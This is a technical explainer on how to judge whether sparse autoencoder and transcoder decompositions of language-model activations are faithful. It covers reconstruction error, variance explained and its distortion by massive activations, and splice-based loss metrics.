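# Faithfulness as the standard for judging decompositions of neural network activations

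## What a decomposition is and what it can be faithful to

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, step by step and in terms a person can follow, how a neural network turns its input into its output. This is hard because the intermediate steps are long lists of unlabeled numbers. A decomposition rewrites such a list as a combination of simpler parts, in the hope that each part means something. Faithfulness is the degree to which those parts, put back together, reproduce the network they came from. It matters because researchers study the parts to draw conclusions about the network.

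### Activations, layers and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it passes a vector, often of several thousand numbers, through a stack of layers that update it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads first add information from earlier tokens. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then computes a function of the current vector x and adds the result to x, giving x + MLP(x). An activation is the vector at one point in this computation for one token. It may be the residual stream, the MLP's output, or the values of the MLP's internal units, called neurons.

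Many neurons have no single meaning, even though they look like natural parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, one of which was active on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

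Overlap between feature directions does little harm when few features are active at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, the vector's projections onto the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, then recovers the correct strengths of t, 0 and 0. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

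### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation from a few of them. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the feature directions in those amounts:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

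Here wᵢ is the encoder's direction for feature i, cᵢ is a bias that sets how easily the feature becomes active, dᵢ is the unit-length direction the feature contributes, and b is a shared offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

a reconstruction term plus a sparsity term, with λ fixing how much error a unit of activity is worth.

A toy example with three-number activations shows the trade-off. It has four features, with directions (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two point opposite ways along the same axis, which is a simple case of superposition. The encoder uses the same four directions, the offset is zero, and every feature has a bias of −0.5. For the activation (−2, 0.3, 1.5), the dot products are −2, 2, 0.3 and 1.5. Adding the bias gives −2.5, 1.5, −0.2 and 1, and the ReLU leaves 0, 1.5, 0 and 1. The two active features give a reconstruction of (−1.5,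 0, 1).

The squared error is 0.59, about 9% of the activation's squared length of 6.34. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.59 + 2.5 = 3.09. Setting the biases to zero would make the reconstruction exact, but three features would be active and the loss would rise to 3.8. Training on this objective therefore favours the imperfect reconstruction, which drops the weak second component and shrinks the other two. Later designs are meant to reduce this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest features and doesn't penalise their size. A JumpReLU SAE passes a value on at full strength if it exceeds a learned threshold. Both still limit how many features can be active, so some error normally remains.

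### From representation to computation

An SAE takes in a vector and returns an approximation of that same vector. A transcoder takes in what enters an MLP and predicts what comes out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it nearly the same architecture as an SAE, with encoder matrix E, decoder matrix D and biases e and g:

z(x) = ReLU(E x + e)

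TC(x) = D z(x) + g

A transcoder's training target is the MLP's output rather than the transcoder's own input. The loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁, where ‖z(x)‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. Dunefsky and colleagues call the squared error the "faithfulness loss", which is a narrower use of the word than most of the claims people make using transcoders.

Transcoders are attractive because they make connections between features easy to compute. Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP is active on Polish surnames, and a researcher wants to know whether it drives some feature after the MLP. The path between them runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an answer found on one sentence may not hold for the next. With transcoders, a feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later layer is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction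 with the later feature's encoder direction. That dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

It is also a property of the transcoder and, as Shi and colleagues stress, describes the original model only so far as the transcoder matches the MLP. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same objection to every explanation drawn from a trained substitute. The evidence is mixed on whether transcoders, though convenient, perform worse than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues found that they performed at least as well on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, while *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did at equal sparsity.

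In the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) described above, each feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is the sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to ℓ. The loss is the sum of the squared errors over all layers plus a sparsity penalty that levels off as a feature grows stronger.

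*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an explicitly low-confidence note, describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a shift from modelling representation to modelling computation, and a more radical one than researchers noticed at the time. When the target is a representation, the features serve as a coordinate system. If they are clear and account for the activation, they describe its contents accurately, even if they are awkward for other purposes. When the target is a computation, a transcoder can have clear features and a small error and still compute the output differently from the original model, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list. Olah also notes that this difference is limited, because every transcoder has to match the true result after a single nonlinear step.

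There is some evidence that a transcoder recovers a computation better than an SAE does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of known vectors, one for each active neuron. The transcoder's normalised error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the MLP's outputs, and its directions were closer to the true vectors, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. However, the setting favours the transcoder, because the MLP already has the sparse form that a transcoder assumes.

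### Clean concepts and faithful parts

Bricken and colleagues list three requirements for a useful decomposition. A person should be able to describe when each feature is active, the feature's downstream effects should fit that description, and the features together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does. These requirements combine two standards, and a decomposition can meet one without meeting the other. The first is concept purity, or monosemanticity, which requires each feature to respond to one coherent concept. The second is faithfulness, which requires the parts to reproduce the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that purity is a property of individual features, so it doesn't establish that the whole set is complete.

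Suppose the toy dictionary's fourth feature, the one along (0, 0, 1), is active only on legal text. A dictionary with only that feature is perfectly pure, but it reconstructs (−2, 0.3, 1.5) as (0, 0, 1) and misses 68% of the squared length.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, derive a tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error for fully monosemantic SAEs. They assume that concepts lie along perpendicular directions and are either present or absent. The average number of active features plus the average squared error then equals the average number of concepts present. For example, if ten concepts are each present in a tenth of inputs, the average number present is 1. A monosemantic SAE that covers seven of them has 0.7 features active on average and an error of 0.3, which comes from the three concepts it leaves out.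 Where concepts often occur together, an SAE limited to few active features can reduce its error by merging them into one feature, so better reconstruction can come with less meaningful features. Mencattini and colleagues offer this as a principle and don't claim that real activations obey the formula.

The opposite failure requires no training. If we leave the 512 neurons of Bricken's model as they are and call each one a part, the reconstruction is exact and the model's behaviour is unchanged, but one of the parts still stands for Korean text, HTTP requests, dialogue and citations together. (A later section covers other exact but useless decompositions, which take more effort to build.) Neurons are unreadable only to a degree, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that on the inputs that activate them most strongly, neurons scored about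 as well for interpretability as transcoder features, but they scored noticeably worse over the wider range of their activity.

A small reconstruction error and plausible labels are weak evidence that the network itself uses an SAE's directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values and trained only the rest. Some of these partly frozen SAEs matched fully trained ones on reconstruction and came close on automated interpretability, where Shi and colleagues give the scores as 0.87 against 0.90. The trained parts did learn something, so this result doesn't prove that SAEs find nothing real.

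### Three senses of faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" to mean agreement at different points in the network, and each kind of agreement has its own tests.

| Sense | What has to agree | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction fidelity | Original and rebuilt activations | Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) |
| Behavioural faithfulness | Outputs of the original and the altered model | Rise in loss, loss recovered, KL divergence, top-token match |
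| Mechanistic faithfulness | The intermediate steps | Responses to perturbations, Jacobian comparison |

FVU is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the mean gives a value of 1.

The behavioural measures use splicing, in which a researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the network unchanged, and looks at the predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends this to check whether reconstruction errors are too large. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call the resulting rise in prediction loss the splice cost. Loss recovered rescales this rise so that deleting the activation scores 0 and leaving it intact scores 1. KL divergence compares the full next-token probability distributions with and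 without the splice.

How well an SAE reconstructs an activation can differ from how well it preserves the model's behaviour, because a layer's output may depend heavily on a small part of its input. In the toy example, the dropped second component makes up 1.4% of the activation's squared length. If the later layers depend on that component alone, the SAE has removed everything they use, even though its total error is only 9%.

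Shabalin and Piotrowski found such a disagreement in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They kept only the most active neurons in the MLP and passed the output through a trained linear correction. The result had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a much higher FVU. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because the linear correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, which the standard transcoder loss does not include. Still, it shows that a ranking by one measure can reverse under the other.

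Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires changing some internal activity in the original model, making the corresponding change in the substitute, and comparing the effects. A Jacobian comparison is a local form of this test, comparing how each layer's output responds to tiny changes in its input in the two models. In Shi and colleagues' six-level scale of claims about features, successful substitution is the fourth level and mechanistic faithfulness is the sixth.

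Ameisen and colleagues report all three kinds of evidence for their CLTs. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When its features replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were chosen so that the original was right but less than 80% confident. For the perturbation tests, they corrected this replacement model on each prompt so that its outputs matched the original's exactly. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so the models could differ in mechanism even though their outputs had matched before the intervention.

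How faithful a decomposition needs to be depends on the claim it supports. A decomposition can show that an activation carries information about legal text even if it has a large error elsewhere in the vector. A large error is a problem for the claim that a concept played no part in an answer, because the concept may be in the part the decomposition left out. A claim about how the model reached its answer needs evidence about the steps themselves, whatever the size of the error. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the problem as one of certification, with the spliced model as a proxy for the original. The common measures do not yet have agreed thresholds. The same dictionary has an error of 11.5%, which sounds small, and a match rate of 50%, which sounds poor, and a reader cannot tell from either number which explanations based on the dictionary are wrong.

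## Reconstruction error and what variance explained can hide

An error of 11.5% is a ratio. It can be small because the decomposition loses little, or because the number underneath the fraction is large. The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² has no natural scale, since one layer's activations can be far longer than another's. FVU therefore divides it by the variance of the activations around their mean x̄:

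FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is an average over tokens. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

Cosine similarity, x · x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖), equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It ignores their lengths, so it doesn't measure shrinkage. In the earlier toy example, the SAE rebuilt (−2, 0.3, 1.5) as (−1.5, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.991, even though one component is missing and the others are a quarter and a third too small. A single large coordinate can also dominate the result. Rebuilding (100, 1, 1) as (100, 0, 0) gives 0.9999. Delisle and Tan cite earlier evidence that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate cosine similarity in real language models.

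FVU has a similar weakness. Take the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Squared lengths add up over perpendicular axes, so the error and the variance both split into one term per axis. If wᵢ is axis i's share of the variance and FVUᵢ is the FVU on that axis alone, then

FVU = Σᵢ wᵢ FVUᵢ.

Each axis contributes to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in proportion to its variance. If one axis has 99% of the variance and another has 1%, a decomposition that reconstructs the first perfectly and misses the second has an FVU of 0.01. One that does the opposite has an FVU of 0.99. FVU does not depend on how the network uses either axis.

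### When one direction makes up most of the variance

Delisle and Tan use this property to separate the first principal component, PC1, from everything else, which they call content. Let v₁ be the unit vector along PC1 and e = x − x̂ the error. By Pythagoras, ‖e‖² = (v₁ · e)² + ‖e⊥‖², where e⊥ is the part of the error perpendicular to v₁. Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives two terms. Rewriting each as a share of variance times an FVU gives

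FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content.

In their SAEs, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is close to zero and the total is approximately (1 − w₁) FVU_content. For GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, w₁ is 0.9685 and the content FVU is 0.1406, which gives a total of 0.0315 × 0.1406 = 0.0044. The SAE therefore explains about 99.6% of the variance but misses 14% of the variance outside PC1. A decomposition that returned only PC1, exactly, would explain 96.9%.

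The gap is much wider in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Its SAE explains 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the content, so the unexplained variance understates the missing content by a factor of about 890.

Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs on ten models from five families, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used middle-layer residual stream activations from five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE was a TopK SAE with 64 active features per token and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation. They measured total and content error for nine of the models, five of which are in the table. The last two columns refer to a remedy described below.

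| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content unexplained | Content unexplained with bypass | Fall in splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 44% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 3% |

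The Qwen SAE explains the most variance of the five and the Gemma SAE the least, with a total error 180 times that of the Qwen SAE. But outside PC1, the Gemma SAE is more accurate than the Qwen SAE. Differences in variance explained between models, or between layers of one model, can therefore mostly reflect how concentrated the activations' variance is in a few directions.

### Massive activations

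The lopsidedness comes from massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLPs write them, and they help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention from later layers. Only 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens in this study had massive activations. Leaving out the first position of each passage lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so dropping the first token doesn't always solve the problem.

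PC1 also affects the models' predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value with the overall average, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, and Qwen's rose from 2.58 to 8.44. When they instead used the average for the same token position, GPT-2's and Llama's losses hardly changed. These two models depend on PC1's value, but the position alone nearly determines it. Most of the variance that an SAE explains in GPT-2 can therefore come from a signal that has little to do with what the text is about.

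Massive activations also affect which features the SAE learns. A TopK SAE doesn't penalize large feature values, so it can reconstruct PC1 with one feature along v₁ or with several features whose components perpendicular to v₁ cancel. There are infinitely many such combinations, and different training runs arrive at different ones. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. About 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Removing only a feature's perpendicular component reproduced most of the rise in loss, which suggests that much of the rise came from breaking the cancellation.

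FVU does not measure whether features recur between runs. Adding a penalty on feature size raised the proportion of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, but content FVU only went from 0.1394 to 0.1387. A researcher choosing between the two kinds of dictionary by reconstruction error would see almost no difference, even after setting PC1 aside.

The size of the problem in published dictionaries depends on how their developers prepared the activations. The median content FVU is 2–5% higher than the total FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times the total for Qwen Scope. OpenAI rescaled every activation to a standard length before encoding it. Measuring one OpenAI dictionary's error on the original activations instead raises the ratio of content FVU to total FVU from 1.03 to 10.9. Qwen Scope's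 developers excluded extreme activations from training, and excluding about 0.8% of tokens from the evaluation as well lowers its ratio to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers tested.

Total FVU also depends on the length of the test passages. For a published Pythia-160M SAE, it was 0.024 on 128-token passages and 0.119 on 2,049-token passages, while content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. First tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages, so PC1 accounts for less of the variance and the ordinary error has more effect on total FVU. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tokens and the scaling.

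### The bypass and what it leaves unexplained

Delisle and Tan's remedy is a bypass. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The later layers still receive the signal they need for attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to use features to represent it. At massive-activation tokens, a standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active features for PC1-related directions.

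The bypass removed about a third of the content error in Qwen-2.5-7B, but less than 5% of it in each of the other eight models. The splice cost fell by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6–11% in the others. In the models with the instability, the proportion of top-50 features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Part of the improvement comes from the extra number that the bypass stores for PC1. With the total of stored numbers held at 64, Qwen kept 99% of its reduction in content error, and three other models kept 68–80% of theirs.

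Variance explained barely reflects the change. In Qwen it rose from 99.963% to 99.976%, about a hundredth of a percentage point, while the degradation from splicing in the reconstruction nearly halved.

Even with the bypass, 11–28% of the content variance remains unexplained. FVU falls as a dictionary grows, although the curves Shi and colleagues report level off above zero. Content FVU excludes the one direction that dominates the total variance, but it still weights the other directions by their variance.

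A dictionary can also score highly even when the few features that an explanation mentions account for much less of the variance. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies a task in which a model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something. At the last token, the full SAE explained 99.7% of the activation's variance, while the fifteen features that the paper interprets as carrying information about the names explained 30.7%. The remaining variance may be unrelated to the names, or it may hold more information about them in a form that those features don't isolate, and we can't tell which from the full SAE's score.

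### Variance and use

A missing 14% or 33% of content variance would do no harm if it did not affect the network's output. If a small error eᵢ along axis i raises the loss by roughly sᵢeᵢ², where sᵢ is the network's sensitivity to that axis, then the total increase in loss is roughly the sum of sᵢeᵢ² over all axes. Squared error instead weights every axis equally. Dropping an axis makes its average squared error equal to its variance, so the loss rises by roughly variance times sensitivity. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines a direction's importance as this product.

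That paper found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions account for 90% of the residual stream's variance after one of the early layers. Keeping only the top eight, which account for about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity to 3,441. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a similar result at GPT-2's final layer, where keeping only 32 dimensions, with 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

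These are severe tests, because keeping any 8 or 32 of 768 dimensions discards a lot, but they show that 95% or 99% of the variance isn't enough to keep the model working. In a comparison that doesn't depend on how many dimensions are kept, the second paper also found that changes along the eight highest-variance directions moved the output about a fifth as much as changes along random directions. The first paper found roughly equal sensitivity across all dimensions when it averaged over tokens. If the first paper is right, FVU misleads mainly because it divides by PC1's huge variance, which makes the error look small even though the loss depends on the error's absolute size. If the second is right, the numerator is misleading too, because it weights errors equally in all directions when some directions affect the output much less than others.

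A low sensitivity to PC1 would be consistent with the damage Delisle and Tan caused by deleting it, because removing such a large component can do harm even if each unit of change has little effect. Still, training an SAE on squared error favors using features where the variance is high. Shi and colleagues mention one such SAE that used 593 features for a direction with almost no effect after the first token, while an end-to-end SAE, which learns partly from the model's outputs, used two.

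The most direct evidence that the variance a component explains can differ from how much the model uses it comes from an experiment at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make a model likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the residual stream shifts the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. Combining this average with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few of these directions.

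They then made a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 J-space directions explained a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance.

To see which part mattered, they asked the model to think of a member of some category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept it had chosen with another from the same category that was not among its ten most likely answers. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainders did so in 5%. Swapping the two words' J-space directions, rather than parts of concept vectors, succeeded in 88%.

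The 5% also seems to depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space values at their original levels throughout the later computation, the remainder's success rate fell to zero. This suggests the remainder worked by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

A decomposition that rebuilt the 93% perfectly but lost the J-space part would have an error of 6–7% on these concept vectors, yet it would lose nearly everything that determined the answer in this task. This case is hypothetical because Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether an SAE's reconstruction keeps the J-space part. Shi and colleagues point out this gap. They also note that the study used proprietary models and say they found no replication of it.

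Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled all the changes to the same size, which enlarged the J-space part relative to the remainder. Its natural length is only about a quarter of the whole vector's, since variance is proportional to the square of length. The 59% and 5% therefore don't show that the J-space part would have the larger effect at its natural size. Some advantage on a naming task is also expected, because the J-space directions are, by construction, the ones that influence which words the model produces. The remainder may matter for other things, since the model could still write fluently and parse its input with its J-space suppressed, although it did poorly on more complex reasoning.

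### Information that squared error does not protect

Variance weighting is one reason a small error can affect something important. Two reconstructions can also have exactly the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) studies this using linear readouts. A linear readout, or probe, is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates that predicts some property, such as whether the input is legal text.

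The simplest case has two tokens, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE A reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and SAE B as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one feature per token and have a total squared error of 0.25. We can fit a probe for a property that only the first token has, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With Deshpande's penalty, an activation of length t gives a prediction of t²/(t² + 1) for its own token. That is 0.5 with the original activations, 0.69 with A's reconstruction and 0.5 with B's, so only B preserves this readout exactly. The reverse is true for a property that only the second token has. Because the two SAEs have the same error and sparsity, a researcher can't tell from those measures which property's readout has been preserved.

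Deshpande turns the difference into a training objective. Let X be a matrix with one activation per row for n tokens, and let y be a list of n target values. The best ridge probe makes the predictions K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ sets the penalty. The distortion for this target is ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖², the squared difference between the predictions of a probe fitted to the originals and one fitted to the reconstructions. A decoder-preserving SAE adds the average distortion over many random targets to the usual reconstruction error.

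The readout measure changes the penalty for dropping a direction. Under squared error, the penalty is σ², the total squared size of the activations along that direction. Under the readout measure, it is (σ²/(σ² + nλ))², which can't exceed 1 and grows little once the direction is strong enough for a probe to use. If nλ = 1, the penalty for dropping a direction with σ² = 100 is a hundred times that for one with σ² = 1 under squared error, but only about four times under the readout measure.

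The new measure doesn't automatically preserve weak directions. Deshpande proves that when the only constraint is the number of axes in the reconstruction and all targets count equally, both measures favor the strongest directions. Changing which directions are kept requires specifying which properties matter. In an artificial dataset with weak features marked for protection, doing this reduced the distortion of the protected readouts by 25%, with no observed rise in reconstruction error.

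On GPT-2, Deshpande used random targets rather than chosen properties. In three pairs of training runs at one layer, the new objective reduced readout distortion by 10.6–11.4%, while reconstruction error stayed the same or fell by up to 0.3%. Readouts clearly improved for about two-thirds of the random targets and clearly worsened for about a tenth. The new objective did not improve how well a few individual features identified named concepts in the one pair of SAEs tested for this, on a Pythia model. The evidence is thin beyond this one layer of a small model, but it shows that ordinary training loses recoverable information that could have been kept with no more reconstruction error.

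The network itself may not be able to use that information. Deshpande fits a new probe to each reconstruction, while the network's later layers keep their old weights. Rotating all the activations together would leave the refitted probes' predictions unchanged, but the later layers would receive their input in the wrong coordinates. Deshpande keeps squared error in the objective to prevent this. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the decoder-preserving SAEs gave output distributions slightly closer to the original model's than standard SAEs did on ordinary web text, with 1–3% lower KL divergence. But accuracy was 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower on the task of identifying which person received something.

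## Measuring the loss when reconstructions replace activations

Deshpande's last two results, on KL divergence and task accuracy, both came from splicing. Papers can score the difference between the original and spliced models' predictions in several ways, and the same splice can look excellent or terrible depending on which score they report.

### Running the splice test

The usual test, described in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), runs the model three times on held-out text. The first run measures the unmodified model's loss. At each position the loss is −ln p(t), where p(t) is the probability the model gave to the token t that actually came next. In the second run, the reconstruction replaces the activation at every token. In the third, a baseline, usually a vector of zeros, replaces it instead. This third run, called an ablation, measures how bad the predictions become when the activation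 carries no information. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the test on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that were not used to train the SAE.

How much a splice replaces depends on where the SAE sits. A reconstruction of the residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have passed on, while a reconstruction of an MLP's output, from an SAE or a transcoder, replaces only what that MLP adds to the stream. In both cases, an error at one token can also change the predictions at later tokens, because attention carries information between them.

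Let L_orig, L_splice and L_abl be the average losses in the three runs. The loss increase (the splice cost, or delta loss in some papers) is

ΔL = L_splice − L_orig.

Loss recovered compares this increase with the damage done by the ablation:

loss recovered = (L_abl − L_splice) / (L_abl − L_orig).

KL divergence needs only the first two runs. If p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and spliced models give to each token v in the vocabulary, then at one position

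KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)),

and the reported figure is the average over positions. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

### How the baseline changes the score

An SAE can score high on loss recovered even when its reconstructions greatly reduce the model's capability. Suppose the original loss is 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), the spliced loss is 3 and the loss with zero ablation is 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%. But a rise of 1 nat means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7, and perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 20.1.

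The score is high because the denominator is large. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model leaves the later layers with no information about the text. A model that gave equal probability to all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a loss of 13 after zeroing is worse than guessing uniformly at random. Any reconstruction that prevents this collapse gets most of the possible score.

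Some researchers use mean ablation instead, replacing the activation with its average over a dataset. The average keeps whatever is common to all inputs and is usually closer to what the later layers normally receive, so it tends to raise the loss less. If the loss with mean ablation were 8, the same SAE would score (8 − 3)/(8 − 2), or 83%, even though the spliced model's predictions would be unchanged. Shi and colleagues point out that published work uses both baselines (the benchmark SAEBench uses zeros, for example) and that the scores are not comparable.

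The choice of site affects the score in a similar way. Suppose that zeroing a single MLP's output raises the loss only from 2 to 2.1, because the rest of the residual stream carries most of the information. An SAE for that MLP with a spliced loss of 2.05 would score 50%. The residual stream SAE in the first example scored 91%, even though it increased the loss by twenty times as much.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) avoids the ablation by dividing the loss increase by the original loss. In the first example, this gives 1/2, or 50% added loss. This ratio is easier to compare between papers because it depends on only two numbers, but it still doesn't measure how hard it would be to regain the lost performance.

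### Loss in units of training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, proposed a more meaningful unit. They asked how much computation it would take to train a language model whose ordinary loss equals the spliced loss. The question has an answer because loss falls fairly predictably as training compute C grows. A common approximation is

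L(C) = E + A C^(−α),

where E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants fitted to a family of models. If C′ is the compute at which this curve reaches L_splice, then

C′/C = ((L_splice − E) / (L_orig − E))^(−1/α).

The table shows this for the spliced loss of 3 and for a much better splice with a loss of 2.1. Both cases use an original loss of 2 and a curve with illustrative values of E = 1.5 and α = 0.15.

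| Measure | Spliced loss of 3 | Spliced loss of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase | 1 nat | 0.1 nats |
| Increase as a share of original loss | 50% | 5% |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation (loss of 13) | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation (loss of 8) | 83.3% | 98.3% |
| Rise in perplexity | 172% | 11% |
| Equivalent training compute | 0.07% | 30% |

Even the splice that recovers 99.1% of the loss is equivalent to discarding 70% of the training compute. The same rise in loss is also more serious in a better model, because each tenth of a nat takes more compute to remove as the loss falls. On this curve, a rise from 4 to 4.1 nats leaves the equivalent of 77% of the compute, compared with 30% for a rise from 2 to 2.1.

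Gao and colleagues applied their measure to an SAE with 16 million features, trained on the residual stream of GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through the network. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. In a footnote, they report that the same SAE's loss recovered, measured against zero ablation, is 98.2%. The two figures are compatible, because if zero ablation raised the loss by 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, which can be a tenfold difference in compute for a strong model. They argue that zero ablation is so damaging that even an SAE that explains the model's behavior very poorly can score well.

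The 10% figure is for one SAE at one layer, and a study of a whole circuit may need reconstructions at many layers. A later section covers what happens when reconstructions replace activations at every layer at once. The measure also requires a loss curve for models trained in the same way as the original, which researchers other than the model's developer rarely have. Two models with equal loss can also have different abilities. A spliced model might be fluent in ways that a model trained with a tenth of the compute is not, but fail completely at something the smaller model can do.

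### What later dictionaries report

More recent work mostly reports the loss increase or loss recovered. Loss recovered can be so close to 100% that it barely separates one dictionary from another. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and those trained on 500 million tokens recovered 99.7%. Their automated interpretability scores differed more, at 0.648 and 0.689. These SAEs also had 1,700 to 1,900 features active per token, compared with 64 in Delisle and Tan's, and it is much easier to preserve a model's behavior with that many. A splice score therefore has to be reported with the L0, the average number of features active per token. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) hold L0 at its original value while they retrain existing SAEs with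 a more flexible activation function. Loss recovered improved, which can't have been due to using more features.

Shi and colleagues describe a case in which ranking SAEs by loss recovered was misleading. The models were trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, so researchers know which facts about the board a dictionary ought to contain. One type of SAE scored higher on loss recovered, but another represented the state of the board as well or better.

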